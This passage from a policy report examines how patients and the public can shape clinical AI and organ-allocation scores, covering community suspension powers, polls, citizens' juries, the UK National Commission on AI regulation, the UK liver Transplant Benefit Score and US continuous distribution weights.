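The strongest proposal for public control comes from Abulibdeh and colleagues, whose *Lancet* viewpoint of June 2026 would give communities the power to suspend harmful AI. They call this "community-owned governance" in the summary that Pakenham-Walsh circulated. They would also have clinicians treat AI as one voice among several in their discussions. They note that clinicians in many poorer countries have so many patients that constant human review is unrealistic. A community body could be especially useful there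 because it would not depend on a doctor having time to check each output.

Such a body would need members who know how the software affects people. For Samuel's clinic, these might include patients with darker skin and people who had received wrong results. But *Perspective on patient and non-academic partner engagement* warns that those most in need, such as the very ill, may be the least able to take part, so members would need to collect other patients' experiences as well as describe their own. They would also need an independent statistician, because otherwise a hospital that opposed a suspension could control the evidence.

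The body should not have to wait for proof of harm. Let p be the probability that a system is faulty, H the net harm it causes each month if it is, and G the net benefit it provides each month if it is not. Suspending it while someone investigates is worthwhile when

p > G / (G + H)

Suppose a sound early warning score prevents 4 serious injuries a month and a faulty one causes 10. The body should suspend the score if it thinks the chance of a fault is above 29%. If a sound score prevented 20 injuries a month, the threshold would be 67%. One alarming story will rarely be enough to suspend a very useful system, but it may be enough to suspend an AI scribe, since doctors can write their own notes for a few weeks.

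The hospital and the body could agree in advance on what would trigger a suspension, such as a set number of serious incidents or a much higher error rate in one group. This would make suspensions less arbitrary and let the hospital prepare a fallback. Without one, suspending the software that reads mammograms could leave women waiting for a second radiologist.

Someone also has to be accountable for a wrongful suspension. If the body suspends a sound early warning score for a month, four patients in the example may suffer serious injuries that the score would have prevented. Making volunteers personally liable would discourage almost anyone from serving, and it would be unfair to hold the hospital fully liable if it had opposed the suspension and shared all its evidence. It would be better for the body to have legal status and insurance, publish its reasons, and be accountable for suspensions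 it ordered carelessly. The hospital would remain responsible for safe care during the suspension.

Institutional review boards are a partial precedent for letting a community body suspend the use of a clinical AI system. They can suspend research that breaks their requirements or causes unexpected serious harm, and they must promptly report their reasons to the researcher, the institution and the responsible government department. But this power belongs to the whole board, including its scientists. A community body could have similar expert help if its suspensions lapsed after two weeks unless an independent clinical reviewer confirmed them.

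US community health centres already come closer to community ownership, because federal law generally requires patients to form a majority on their governing boards, which approve the budget and choose the services. These boards could refuse to pay for an AI tool, or allow it only if they can suspend its use. But Brad Wright found in 2013 that many patient members had a higher social status than the people the centres mostly serve.

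## What the public asks for and whether it changes policy

Only a few patients can sit on a hospital's AI committee, but regulators and governments can hear from many more people through polls, consultations and deliberative panels. Participants do not make the final decision, so their influence depends on what the organisers ask and whether anyone acts on the answers.

### What polls find

People are much more comfortable with medical AI when a doctor can overrule it. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) describes a November survey of 5,330 US adults by the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America. 56% would be comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment if their doctor could change those decisions. Only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review.

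The survey also asked who should make the decision. For scans, 53% were comfortable with AI deciding if a doctor could override it, about the same as the 52% who were comfortable with a doctor deciding with some help from AI. With no doctor involved, 13% were comfortable. The answers about choosing medicines followed the same pattern. People seem to trust doctors' power to override AI, but in the experiments with planted errors, doctors often accepted wrong advice they were free to reject.

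In a separate survey of 1,007 clinicians, only 36% of doctors thought most of their patients would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could override. This suggests that many doctors underestimate how open patients are to AI. Thompson's article presents the result as a sign that patients are more comfortable with AI than doctors are, but the figure measures doctors' guesses about their patients, not their own comfort.

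Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports a June survey that asked 3,488 US adults about eight tasks. For each task, respondents could accept AI working alone, accept it only with a final human review, or reject it. The table shows five of the eight tasks. The remaining respondents for each task were unsure or did not answer.

| Task | AI alone | AI with human review | No AI |
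|---|---|---|---|
| Translating for a patient | 26% | 52% | 12% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 13% | 56% | 23% |
| Analysing medical scans | 6% | 60% | 26% |
| Making a diagnosis | 3% | 47% | 41% |
| Deciding an insurance claim | 5% | 38% | 46% |

The wording of a question can greatly change the apparent result. Half of Pew's respondents would accept AI making a diagnosis, nearly all of them only if a human reviewed it. When Pew asked the same people how they felt about AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, only 30% were comfortable and 60% were not. A minister who wanted to speed up AI could quote Gallup's 56%, and an opponent could quote Pew's 60%.

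Patients already wanted doctors to stay in control before today's chatbots existed. In a study published in 2021, Lennartz and colleagues surveyed 229 patients due for a CT or MRI scan at a hospital in Cologne. Of those who answered, 96% said they would side with the doctor if a doctor and an AI disagreed about a diagnosis.

Public support may also be falling as people see more of the technology. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that 42% of US adults were open to AI in health care in 2026, down from 52% in 2024. But 51% had relied on AI for an important health decision without consulting a professional. People who tell pollsters they want a doctor in charge may still act on a chatbot's advice when they can't easily see a doctor.

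### Questions about patients' own control

In most of these questions, people choose between AI and a doctor. They can't say that they want to decide for themselves whether to allow AI, so their answers can't show that the public is content not to decide.

Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* reports that 53% of adults in its June survey thought they had little or no say over whether their providers use AI. While 21% were comfortable with the say they had, 63% wanted more. This is the best evidence that people want some control of their own, but "more say" could mean anything from receiving a leaflet to having a veto.

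Verasight's *Many Americans want permission before AI is used in their healthcare* reports a smaller poll of 1,000 US adults in November 2025. Respondents could say they wanted to be asked for permission before their health system used AI to diagnose them or choose a treatment. Even this question did not mention the possible downsides of refusing. A better poll would ask whether people would wait an extra two weeks for a scan that two radiologists read without AI, and whether they would prefer a right to refuse or a right to a second reading.

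The public more clearly wants to be told when AI is used. Pew found that 72% of US adults consider it extremely or very important that providers tell them when they use AI, though 46% were not sure whether theirs ever had. In a survey by the Patients Association, a British charity, 49% of respondents believed that AI had played a part in their care, but only 10% said anyone had clearly told them so (Digital Health News, *Patients call for transparency around the use of AI in healthcare*). Because disclosure is poor, some of the 49% may be wrong.

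King's College London's *Use of AI in healthcare*, based on a poll of 2,093 UK adults in March 2026, reports strong demand for regulation and a gap between men and women on almost every measure. Gaps like this make it hard to know what "the public" thinks. In Pew's survey, 86% of White adults but only 64% of Black adults thought a provider should tell them about AI that makes a diagnosis.

### How a deliberative panel works

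Polls work badly for questions that people have never had reason to think about. In the earlier example of a hospital's risk score, a lower alarm threshold added 24 false alarms for each extra deteriorating patient it found. Few people could say on the phone whether this is a good exchange, because they don't know what a false alarm costs. A deliberative panel gives them time to find out. The hospital could run one as follows:

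1. Selection: the hospital writes to 5,000 local households, and 200 people volunteer. The organisers draw 40 of them by lot, in proportions that match the local population by age, sex, ethnicity and education.
2. Evidence: a nurse describes what happens on a ward during a false alarm, a statistician explains the figures, and a man whose wife deteriorated unnoticed tells his story. Panel members question all three and can ask for other witnesses.
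3. Discussion: members talk in small groups. A facilitator with no stake in the outcome makes sure that one confident person does not dominate.
4. Conclusions: the panel recommends accepting up to 15 false alarms for each extra patient found, and its report includes the views of members who disagreed.

The lower threshold exceeds this limit, so the hospital would have to look for a setting between its two thresholds. A poll could hardly have produced an answer this useful. But only 4% of the households had a volunteer, and people who give up their weekends to discuss hospital software may be unusually interested in it. The organisers also choose the question and most of the witnesses, so they have a lot of influence over the answer.

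In Britain, van der Veer and colleagues (2021) held two citizens' juries (deliberative panels) of 18 people each. Over five days, the jurors considered whether they would accept a less accurate AI system if it could explain its decisions. For medical uses such as diagnosing a stroke, they generally preferred accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they gave explanations at least as much weight as accuracy. This is some evidence against making explanations the main protection for patients, although the jurors did not have to choose between accuracy and a right to contest a diagnosis.

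Carter and colleagues (2024) describe an Australian citizens' jury of 30 people that met over 18 days, mostly online, to decide under which circumstances, "if any", health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The jury could have answered "none" but set conditions, including an independently governed charter for AI in health care and protection for patients' rights and choices. Because researchers convened the jury, no public body had to reply.

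The Health Foundation, a British charity, and the polling company Ipsos held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York in March and April 2026. The charity drew five principles from the workshops. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), four of these are that accuracy is the public's top priority, that human oversight is a critical condition for using AI, that regulation should be proportionate to the risk, and that AI should not lead to worse care for any group.

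The principles on accuracy and oversight may conflict. If AI becomes so accurate at some task that a doctor's corrections do more harm than good, as Emanuel and his co-authors argue, people will have to give up some accuracy or some oversight. Pollsters seldom ask people which they would choose. A panel would be well suited to this question because its members could hear the evidence on both sides and say how large a gain in accuracy would justify removing the doctor.

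### The UK's National Commission

The Health Foundation's workshops contributed to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, the clearest recent case of a government asking the public about clinical AI and then changing its plans. The MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, set up the Commission in September 2025 as an advisory body with no legal powers. Patients, charities, companies and professional bodies, including the radiologists' body, gave evidence. The Commission's deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, is England's Patient Safety Commissioner.

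The UK government's *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI* announced that experts from companies such as Google and Microsoft would join clinicians, researchers and patient advocates to advise on safely speeding up access to AI. Because the government set this aim before the Commission heard from anyone, the public could influence the conditions for using AI in the NHS much more easily than the decision to use more of it. The aim left little room to reject AI altogether, unlike the question put to the Australian jury.

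The MHRA says that the Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, but they took part in very different ways. Ipsos ran a nationally representative poll, and the Commission's public call for evidence received 761 responses, from companies and professionals as well as patients. The workshops involved 78 people, less than 1% of the total, who had by far the most time to consider the issues.

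In the call for evidence, 73% of respondents did not think the current rules ensure safety and performance, and 65% wanted more checks on products already in use, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The respondents were people and organisations who chose to take part, so these percentages are a poor guide to the views of the whole population. The responses are more useful for identifying problems. HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) mentions complaints that people don't know about the Yellow Card scheme for reporting harm, and that reporting varies between different parts of the health service.

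### What became of the requests

The Commission published 44 recommendations on September 10, 2026. The table compares some of them with what patients and other respondents had asked for.

| Request | Recommendation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong safety standards | Monitor AI devices throughout their working life, and fine manufacturers that break the law | Adopted |
| Clearer communication when things go wrong | Let the public search for safety information on each AI medical device, including incidents | Adopted, but only for medical devices |
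| Better incident reporting | Improve the Yellow Card scheme and make reporting routes clearer | Adopted |
| To know when AI is used | An expectation that patients will be informed, with a "proportionate approach" | Softened |
| Accountability and redress | The health department should bring organisations together to ensure that patients have access to redress | Softened |
| Meaningful human oversight | Train staff, and make clear who is responsible for what | Partly adopted, through duties on institutions |
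| Clear consent before private companies use NHS patient data | No right to consent in the MHRA's announcement or HTN's summary | Apparently not adopted |

It is defensible to tell patients more about some uses of AI than others, because people don't care about all uses equally. In Pew's US survey, 81% wanted to know about AI that analyses scans, and 56% about AI that schedules appointments. But a hospital could easily misjudge which uses matter to patients. The software that sorted Ruth's referral looks like an administrative tool, but it determined how long she waited.

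The recommendation on redress is weaker. If an NHS hospital's AI misses Ruth's cancer, she can already complain or sue for negligence. The Commission recommends that the health department and its partners work out how patients will get redress as AI spreads, but the recommendation doesn't yet give her a new way to claim compensation or make it easier to prove what went wrong.

With public safety information, someone like Samuel could look up skin-cancer software before accepting its rating and find that other patients had reported missed melanomas. The search would cover only products that count as medical devices, and the Commission also wants clearer rules on when administrative tools and some low-risk decision support don't count. Products that stopped counting as devices would probably no longer appear in the search. But the Commission also thinks that some products manufacturers currently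 declare low-risk may need more outside oversight.

Neither the MHRA's announcement nor HTN's summary includes a right for patients to refuse AI, demand human review of its output, or stop a product's use. Patients who want to opt out have made more progress with AI scribes. Digital Health News' *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* says that NHS England's guidance already supports telling patients about scribes and letting them opt out. But clinics can disregard guidance more easily than a law.

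### The government's response

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, less than four weeks after the Commission published them, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Such complete acceptance is unusual, and it reflects how open-ended many of the recommendations are. For example, a government can accept that organisations should work together on redress without deciding what patients will get.

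Acceptance has not changed the law yet. The law firm Burges Salmon explains in *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) that the MHRA will publish a detailed plan with responsibilities and deadlines by spring 2027. The earliest commitments mainly concern manufacturers. The MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on how they can change AI devices after release, and a consultation by spring 2027 on which software counts as a device. Guidance on transparency is one of several projects that should mostly progress during 2027.

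A programme board will oversee all this and meet every quarter. Burges Salmon lists its members as representatives of regulators, health bodies, research organisations and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but does not list any patients. The people who asked to know about AI in their care may therefore be absent when officials decide what "proportionate" means. Adding two or three patient members would be a simple way to correct this.

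### Who influenced the recommendations

The MHRA says that the recommendations on the expectation to be informed and on continuous monitoring of AI devices respond directly to the Health Foundation's research. But industry also claims influence over some of these recommendations. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, compared its submission with the Commission's ten main findings from the call for evidence and reported that six matched, including those on proportionate regulation and continuous monitoring. techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted* adds that the final recommendations turned this agreement into concrete proposals.

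Both accounts could be true, since patients and companies can want the same thing for different reasons. Patients want monitoring because a product may become less accurate, while companies may accept it in return for faster market entry. When everyone asks for something, its adoption is weak evidence of who persuaded the Commission. The expectation that patients be informed is better evidence of public influence, because it mainly benefits patients and they consistently asked for it.

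Disagreements would be a much better test of whether the public changes policy. If patients want a right to refuse AI and hospitals think it would cost too much, the outcome shows whose view carried more weight. The Commission could make this visible by publishing each request from the public next to its decision and reasons. It could also write down its provisional view before a panel meets, so readers could see whether the panel changed it.

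### Being heard and deciding

A panel's small size is a good reason not to treat its conclusions as votes. Even if the 78 workshop participants had been a random sample of the population, a result of 50% among them would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. About one in five such samples would include nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. Organisers can reduce this problem by deliberately recruiting people from small groups, and the Commission held separate discussions with groups that consultations seldom reach.

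A panel's size matters less when its task is to find good reasons. If one participant points out that deaf patients can't use a voice-based chatbot, the point is right even if nobody else in the room had thought of it. Panels can therefore give valuable advice without representing the population exactly. A binding decision needs stronger grounds, because panel members would be deciding for millions of people who never chose them and can't vote them out.

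An older British example shows that an institution can take a panel seriously and still reject its advice. NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments are worth their cost, set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public in 2002. In 2006 most of the council wanted NICE to make some allowance for the "rule of rescue", the impulse to save an identifiable person in immediate danger even at very high cost. NICE declined because the money would come from other patients, who are just as real even though nobody can identify them.

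NICE's reason was good, and publishing it let anyone examine and dispute it. Requiring officials to reply in this way would give panels on clinical AI more influence without letting a few dozen people overrule a regulator. It would work best for narrow questions about values, such as how many false alarms a hospital should accept, where officials can't easily claim that the panel misunderstood the technology.

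For individual patients, much depends on how the MHRA's plan puts into practice the expectation that they will be informed. The NHS's standard contract already requires hospital trusts to introduce Martha's Rule. If it also required them to tell patients about AI that affects their diagnosis, treatment or place in a queue, the NHS could enforce that requirement, and patients who weren't told could complain of a specific breach.

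## Public influence over the scores that allocate organs

A deliberative panel can say how much weight a younger patient's extra years of life should get, but its answer takes effect only when someone builds it into a rule, such as a transplant score. Every choice about what the score counts moves some patients up the list and others down.

The UK has used the Transplant Benefit Score for livers since March 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ allocation, expected the score to gain more years of life from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*. The score is a conventional statistical model based on the records of past patients, and it is much simpler than software that reads scans. But it is still a fair test of public control over clinical AI, because it ranks patients automatically, they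 have no practical way to opt out, and few could work out their own score. A machine-learning model might predict survival better, but somebody would still have to decide how many years of survival to count.

### How the score ranks patients

The British Liver Trust explains that about half of donated livers come from people who died of a brain injury, and that the score mainly determines who is offered these. The other half, from people whose hearts had stopped, go to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient.

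According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), a computer scores every suitable patient for each liver, using 21 facts about the patient, such as their latest test results, and 7 about the donor, such as age. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Because the score depends partly on the donor, a patient may come first for one liver and tenth for the next.

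The score combines two predictions:

benefit = predicted survival with the transplant − predicted survival without it

Both predictions stop at five years. A day on which a patient has a 90% chance of being alive adds 0.9 of a day to that patient's total, so nobody's predicted survival can exceed about 1,826 days.

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) describes how the designers chose this formula. They built one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. Then they simulated who would have received livers under each model alone and under the two combined, with patients whose records they had not used to build the models. They compared deaths on the waiting list and years of life under each option, and chose the combination.

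A few patients need a transplant for reasons that survival predictions don't capture, such as constant, unbearable itching. They are on a separate list, ordered mostly by waiting time. About a tenth of the livers offered at this stage, chosen at random, go to patients on that list.

### Five years or twenty

The five-year limit can decide who comes first. The table shows two invented patients who could both use the same liver.

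| | 30-year-old | 62-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Over five years: with a transplant | 4.8 years | 4.3 years |
| Over five years: without one | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| Benefit over five years | 0.6 years | 1.8 years |
| Over twenty years: with a transplant | 17 years | 10.5 years |
| Over twenty years: without one | 9 years | 3.5 years |
| Benefit over twenty years | 8 years | 7 years |

Extending the period over which the score counts benefit from five years to twenty gives the liver to the 30-year-old instead of the 62-year-old. The 30-year-old will probably survive the next five years even without a transplant, so most of the benefit comes after the five-year limit and isn't counted.

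The British Liver Trust describes two other goals that the NHS considered. A score based on need would favor the patient with the shortest survival without a transplant, who is the 62-year-old under either time limit. A score based on utility would favor the patient likely to live longest with the new liver, who is the 30-year-old under either limit. In this example, the time limit reverses the order only when the score is based on benefit.

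The designers set the five-year limit because they lacked longer-term data when the scheme began. Predictions over twenty years would also be much less certain. But counting a year of life fully within the first five years and not at all afterwards is a value choice that statistics can't settle. A longer limit would also be a value choice, and it would tend to move older patients down the list.

### Younger patients' lower scores

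In 2024, researchers estimated how much the score favours older patients. They combined records of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit with representative synthetic data. Patients aged 60 or over and those aged 25 to 49 had the same median score, 56, on UKELD, the UK's standard measure of liver disease severity. But the older group's median benefit score was nearly twice as high.

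| Median prediction | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Older and younger patients have almost the same predicted survival after a transplant, partly because the five-year limit leaves out most of the younger patients' advantage. The difference in their scores comes from predicted survival without a transplant. Some older patients could score highly enough to expect an offer even with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. The scores used in the US and by Eurotransplant, which allocates organs across several European countries, did not favour either age group.

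This was a model of how the score treats patients, not a count of who received livers. The researchers also warned that short follow-up and biases in the waiting list data might make the predictions inaccurate. But if older patients die sooner than younger ones with similar test results, there is a good case for treating them first. After the score came into use, death rates on the waiting list became more equal across age groups. Making the score fairer to 30-year-olds could therefore lead to the deaths of some 62-year-olds, and better data can reduce this conflict but not remove it.

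### Waiting list deaths and the score's faults

The score's designers report that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in its first two years and that survival after a transplant did not worsen. This is good evidence that the scheme initially did what NHSBT wanted, although other changes in care may have contributed.

The later results are less clear, and the early fall has not lasted in every year. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, a monitoring report from October 2025, gives the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. That share was 10% to 11% in the years before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since. The pandemic disrupted transplants in some of those years, so the score may not have caused the worse results.

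The score also caused an unintended problem for people with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. These patients are hard to rank by test results because the liver may still work fairly well while the tumour grows too large for a transplant to help. According to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, NHSBT adjusted the algorithm after finding the problem through monitoring. In March 2023, doctors published a letter in *The Lancet* about "implausible" results from the score and the need for transparency. Two years later, the patient organisations were still asking whether the adjustment had worked.

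NHSBT has made other corrections. In October 2022 it updated the estimates behind the whole score, and the new version took account of whether a patient was in hospital. This factor was statistically significant for patients without cancer, but NHSBT set it to zero in May 2023 after its monitoring committee and senior members of its liver advisory group had discussed it.

| Problem | Who identified it | Response |
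|---|---|---|
| Untested software change in September 2019 altered how many patients appeared as candidates for named offers | NHSBT reported it, but did not say who noticed | Removed after eight days |
| Unintended effect on liver cancer patients | NHSBT's monitoring, with criticism from outside doctors | Adjusted algorithm |
| Effect of being in hospital | Monitoring committee and senior advisory group members | Set to zero in May 2023 |
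| Low scores for younger patients | Researchers, while patients reported long waits | Covered by the 2025 review |
| Poor quality of life has no effect on the main score | Patients and charities | Covered by the 2025 review |

Specialists were better placed to find most of the technical faults because they could compare many patients or run the model themselves. Patients' main contribution was to point out that the score was not designed to measure quality of life during the wait. Even a model that predicts survival perfectly can count years of severe illness as no worse than any others. In the charities' statement, one patient describes being too ill by the second year of waiting to do anything but nap on the sofa, and others report suicidal thoughts.

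### The 2025 review

NHSBT began a full review of the scheme and invited patients, families and professionals to give their views. The seven organisations published their statement on April 14, 2025, and 103 people signed it within a week. The organisations asked NHSBT to have the algorithm peer reviewed and explained clearly, include quality of life, reconsider the weight given to age, keep monitoring the scheme with patients involved, and publish the results of its consultation. They also wanted the score to put more emphasis on years of life beyond the five-year limit.

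The review committee adopted much of this in its draft report that September. PSC Support's *NLOS* responds to the draft on behalf of people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that often begins in early adulthood. The table compares the charities' requests with the committee's recommendations, as PSC Support describes them.

| The charities' request | The committee's draft recommendation |
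|---|---|
| Review the weight of age | Do not use age as an unadjusted variable |
| Include quality of life | Include it in a score based on need, along with more clinical factors |
| Explain the algorithm | Adopt a simpler design, and provide a tool for calculating scores |
| Count more years after a transplant | Base the score on need, which would make this less relevant |
| Continue monitoring | Keep monitoring the scheme and refining it |

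The committee also recommended letting patients appeal their priority. PSC Support argues that such appeals can work only if patients can see and understand their scores. Kathryn faced the same obstacle with her overdose score.

A score based on need would not necessarily help younger patients. In the invented example, the 62-year-old has less time left without a transplant, so a need score that uses age could still put that patient first. If the score ignored age, as UKELD does, two patients with the same test results would rank equally. Quality of life could then decide between them, but the committee found no well-tested way to measure it for this purpose. Patients would also have a reason to exaggerate, because their answers about quality of life would affect their chance of a liver.

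As with the National Commission, it is hard to tell who persuaded the committee. The Edinburgh researchers had already argued the point about age, and doctors had criticised the score's lack of transparency. The recommendation on quality of life is the best evidence that patients influenced the committee, because it rests largely on their experience of waiting.

Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work of implementing it. Rowe co-wrote both the Edinburgh study and the *Lancet* letter, so one of the score's critics is now helping to replace it. But NHSBT does not seem to have introduced a new liver score by December 2026. Patients have reason to worry about delay because, according to PSC Support, the review found that changes to the scheme agreed by NHSBT's advisers were still not in place more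 than five years later. The charity wants the new scheme to have enough money and suitable IT systems, without which patients can argue successfully for changing a score but see no change in who gets a liver.

Until then, some patients can still get a liver through doctors' discretion rather than their score. PSC Support says the livers that centres allocate themselves are a lifeline for some of the people it represents, and it wants centres to keep this power until a new system has proved fair. These livers accounted for about a quarter of transplants from deceased donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years. Discretion can correct a bad ranking, but patients may find it even harder to learn why a doctor chose someone else.

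NHSBT went further with hearts, announcing on December 2, 2026 that urgently ill children would get priority over adults for suitable adult hearts from the following week, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). These children had waited up to five times as long as urgent adult patients. NHSBT expects the change to increase children's heart transplants by a third, but some adults will now wait longer. The decision followed criticism from children's heart doctors, pressure from families and debates in Parliament. Families can influence allocation without a formal vote, but this route favours groups that attract public sympathy, and adults with heart failure are less likely than children to get news coverage.

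### Who votes on UK liver policy

Patients have a formal place in discussions of UK liver policy, but the rules do not list them as voters. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) takes advice from its Liver Advisory Group. NHSBT's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* gives one vote to each transplant centre, whose representatives are clinicians, and one to the representative for child patients. With seven centres, there are eight votes, and the chair votes only to break a tie.

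NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Liver Patient Group* provides for two independently appointed lay members on each organ advisory group. It also sets up a separate forum where patients can question NHSBT, raise concerns and comment on policies, but it does not give patients a vote on the score.

Patients' position became somewhat stronger in 2025, when NHSBT recruited patient partners for all its organ advisory groups and changed the rules so that a meeting is valid only if they are present, Manas's bulletin reports. Similarly, a US research ethics board can't approve a study without a non-scientist present. The NHSBT rule prevents doctors from settling a question with no patient in the room, but they can still decide against the patients' advice. NHSBT's medical director and senior managers, not the advisory group, make the final decisions.

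Two patient votes out of ten would rarely change a result. It might help more if NHSBT had to reply publicly to patients' advice, as NICE did to its Citizens Council, and show whom each change would affect. For the five-year limit, NHSBT would have to show how many patients of each age would gain or lose under several alternatives.

### How the US public helped to weight a score

The US has asked the public about the weights inside a score much more directly. Its transplant network, the OPTN, has been developing a system called continuous distribution. Older rules sorted patients into categories, with sharp boundaries such as the age limit that affected Sarah Murnaghan and the 250-nautical-mile circle around a lung donor. Continuous distribution replaces these boundaries with points:

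score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is the patient's rating on one criterion, from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight of that criterion. The weights add up to 100.

The network invited patients, professionals and the public to help choose the weights by comparing criteria in pairs. A participant might say whether urgency or survival after a transplant matters more, and by how much. Suppose someone considers urgency twice as important as survival, and survival twice as important as how easily the organ can reach the patient. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, or about 57%, 29% and 14%. Real answers are often less consistent, so the method finds the weights that fit them best.

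The system began with lungs in March 2023. The table applies the original lung weights to two invented patients with invented ratings.

| Criterion | Weight | Adult's rating | Adult's points | Teenager's rating | Teenager's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 25 | 0.8 | 20 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Survival after the transplant | 25 | 0.7 | 17.5 | 0.8 | 20 |
| Being hard to match, for example because of blood group | 15 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 | 3 |
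| Being under 18 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of getting the lungs to the patient | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.4 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | | 49.5 | | 57 |

The teenager gets the first offer. If being under 18 were worth 10 points and urgency 35, the adult would lead by 57.5 to 51. Anyone who can multiply can see why and can dispute the weight responsible. This is a great advantage over the UK's score, in which age affects two survival predictions and the time limit further changes the effect of age.

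The network's board, rather than the public, had the final say on the weights. It approved them in December 2021, after the network's lung committee had considered the comparisons along with computer simulations of who would receive lungs. Federal rules reserve at least a quarter of the board's seats for transplant patients, donors and their families. These members can vote, unlike the lay members in the UK's terms of reference, but the rest of the board can outvote them. Anyone could take part in the comparison exercise, so its results might have reflected the views of transplant professionals and well-organised patients more than those of the general public.

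Simulations were necessary because people can choose sensible weights without foreseeing their effects. After the launch, patients with blood group O received fewer lungs than the network had expected from the simulations, so it changed the points for blood group in September 2023. Monitoring mattered as much as the original consultation, as it did for the UK's cancer patients.

Progress with other organs has been slow. In June 2025, a liver subcommittee was still discussing how continuous distribution would work with the boards that review exceptional cases (OPTN, 2025). Delays in federal contracts have held up the committees' work on hearts, according to Medindia's April 2026 report *Pediatric Heart Transplant Paradox*. The proposed heart system would give children extra points.

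HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) reports that the US still allocates donor hearts by six categories of urgency, and describes a new urgency score based on five laboratory results and four kinds of treatment device. The new score ranked patients' risk with an accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the categories, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It would improve the urgency rating in a formula like the one for lungs, but would not show how much weight the formula should give to urgency.

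### What the public should not decide

If the public is asked to set the weights, it may penalise unpopular patients. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues asked 172 UK adults which predictions should count in allocating livers. Most would use a prediction that someone will take their medicines reliably (78.6%) or drink less alcohol (76.5%). Far fewer would use predictions of criminality (24.7%) or of contribution to society (21.2%). Most respondents sensibly distinguished behaviour that affects the transplant from a person's general worth, but about a fifth to a quarter would count general worth too.

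In the early 1960s, a mostly lay committee in Seattle chose which patients would get scarce dialysis treatment, and it considered their income, education, occupation and future potential. Its members represented the community in some sense, but patients with a steady job and a family had an advantage over those without.

Public influence therefore needs limits that a majority can't remove, such as a ban on criteria about social worth. Enforcing these limits requires technical help, because a factor in the score can act as a proxy for one that isn't listed. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues point out that the UK score includes hepatitis C status. The virus can affect how well a transplant works, but it is also associated with alcohol use and injecting drugs. The researchers defend using predictions of behaviour that affects the transplant, but people who agree to a medical criterion should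 know that it may also lower some patients' priority because of how they are expected to behave.

### Appeals for patients outside the rules

Since 2011, the UK has also had an appeals panel for patients whom the normal rules keep off the liver waiting list. Only clinicians at the seven transplant centres can submit an appeal, so patients can't apply directly. Each of the other six centres has one vote, and an adult's appeal normally succeeds if at least four vote in favour. The panel normally decides within five working days, but centres have 12 hours to respond if the patient may die within days.

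The panel received 149 appeals from 2011 to 2020. It approved 128 and declined 19, and centres withdrew the other two. All ten appeals for children succeeded. Of the 118 adults the panel approved, 95 received a transplant, and 90% of those were alive five years later. Many of the others became too ill while they waited. Approval puts a patient on the list but does not raise their position on it.

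These results suggest that the panel can make exceptions without wasting livers, but they don't show whether everyone with a good case gets a hearing. The panel received about 15 appeals a year, while more than 900 adults typically join the waiting list each year, and nobody knows how many patients wanted an appeal that their doctors would not submit. Doctors probably filter out many hopeless cases, which saves time when a decision is urgent. But a patient who disagrees with the transplant team needs another route, such as a right to have a second centre consider submitting the appeal.

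In the US, similarly, a liver patient who wants an exception score must first persuade their transplant hospital to request one. The hospital can do so if the usual score does not reflect the patient's condition, and can appeal if a review board refuses, according to UNOS, the non-profit that has long helped to run the transplant system.

The appeals the UK review proposed would cover priority, so they could affect many more people. They would also be harder to judge fairly, because moving one patient up moves others down. A mistake in a patient's data should be easy to correct, and other patients have no good claim to benefit from the mistake. An appeal based on severe itching or exhaustion is harder to decide, since someone lower on the list may have the same symptoms and no one to appeal for them.

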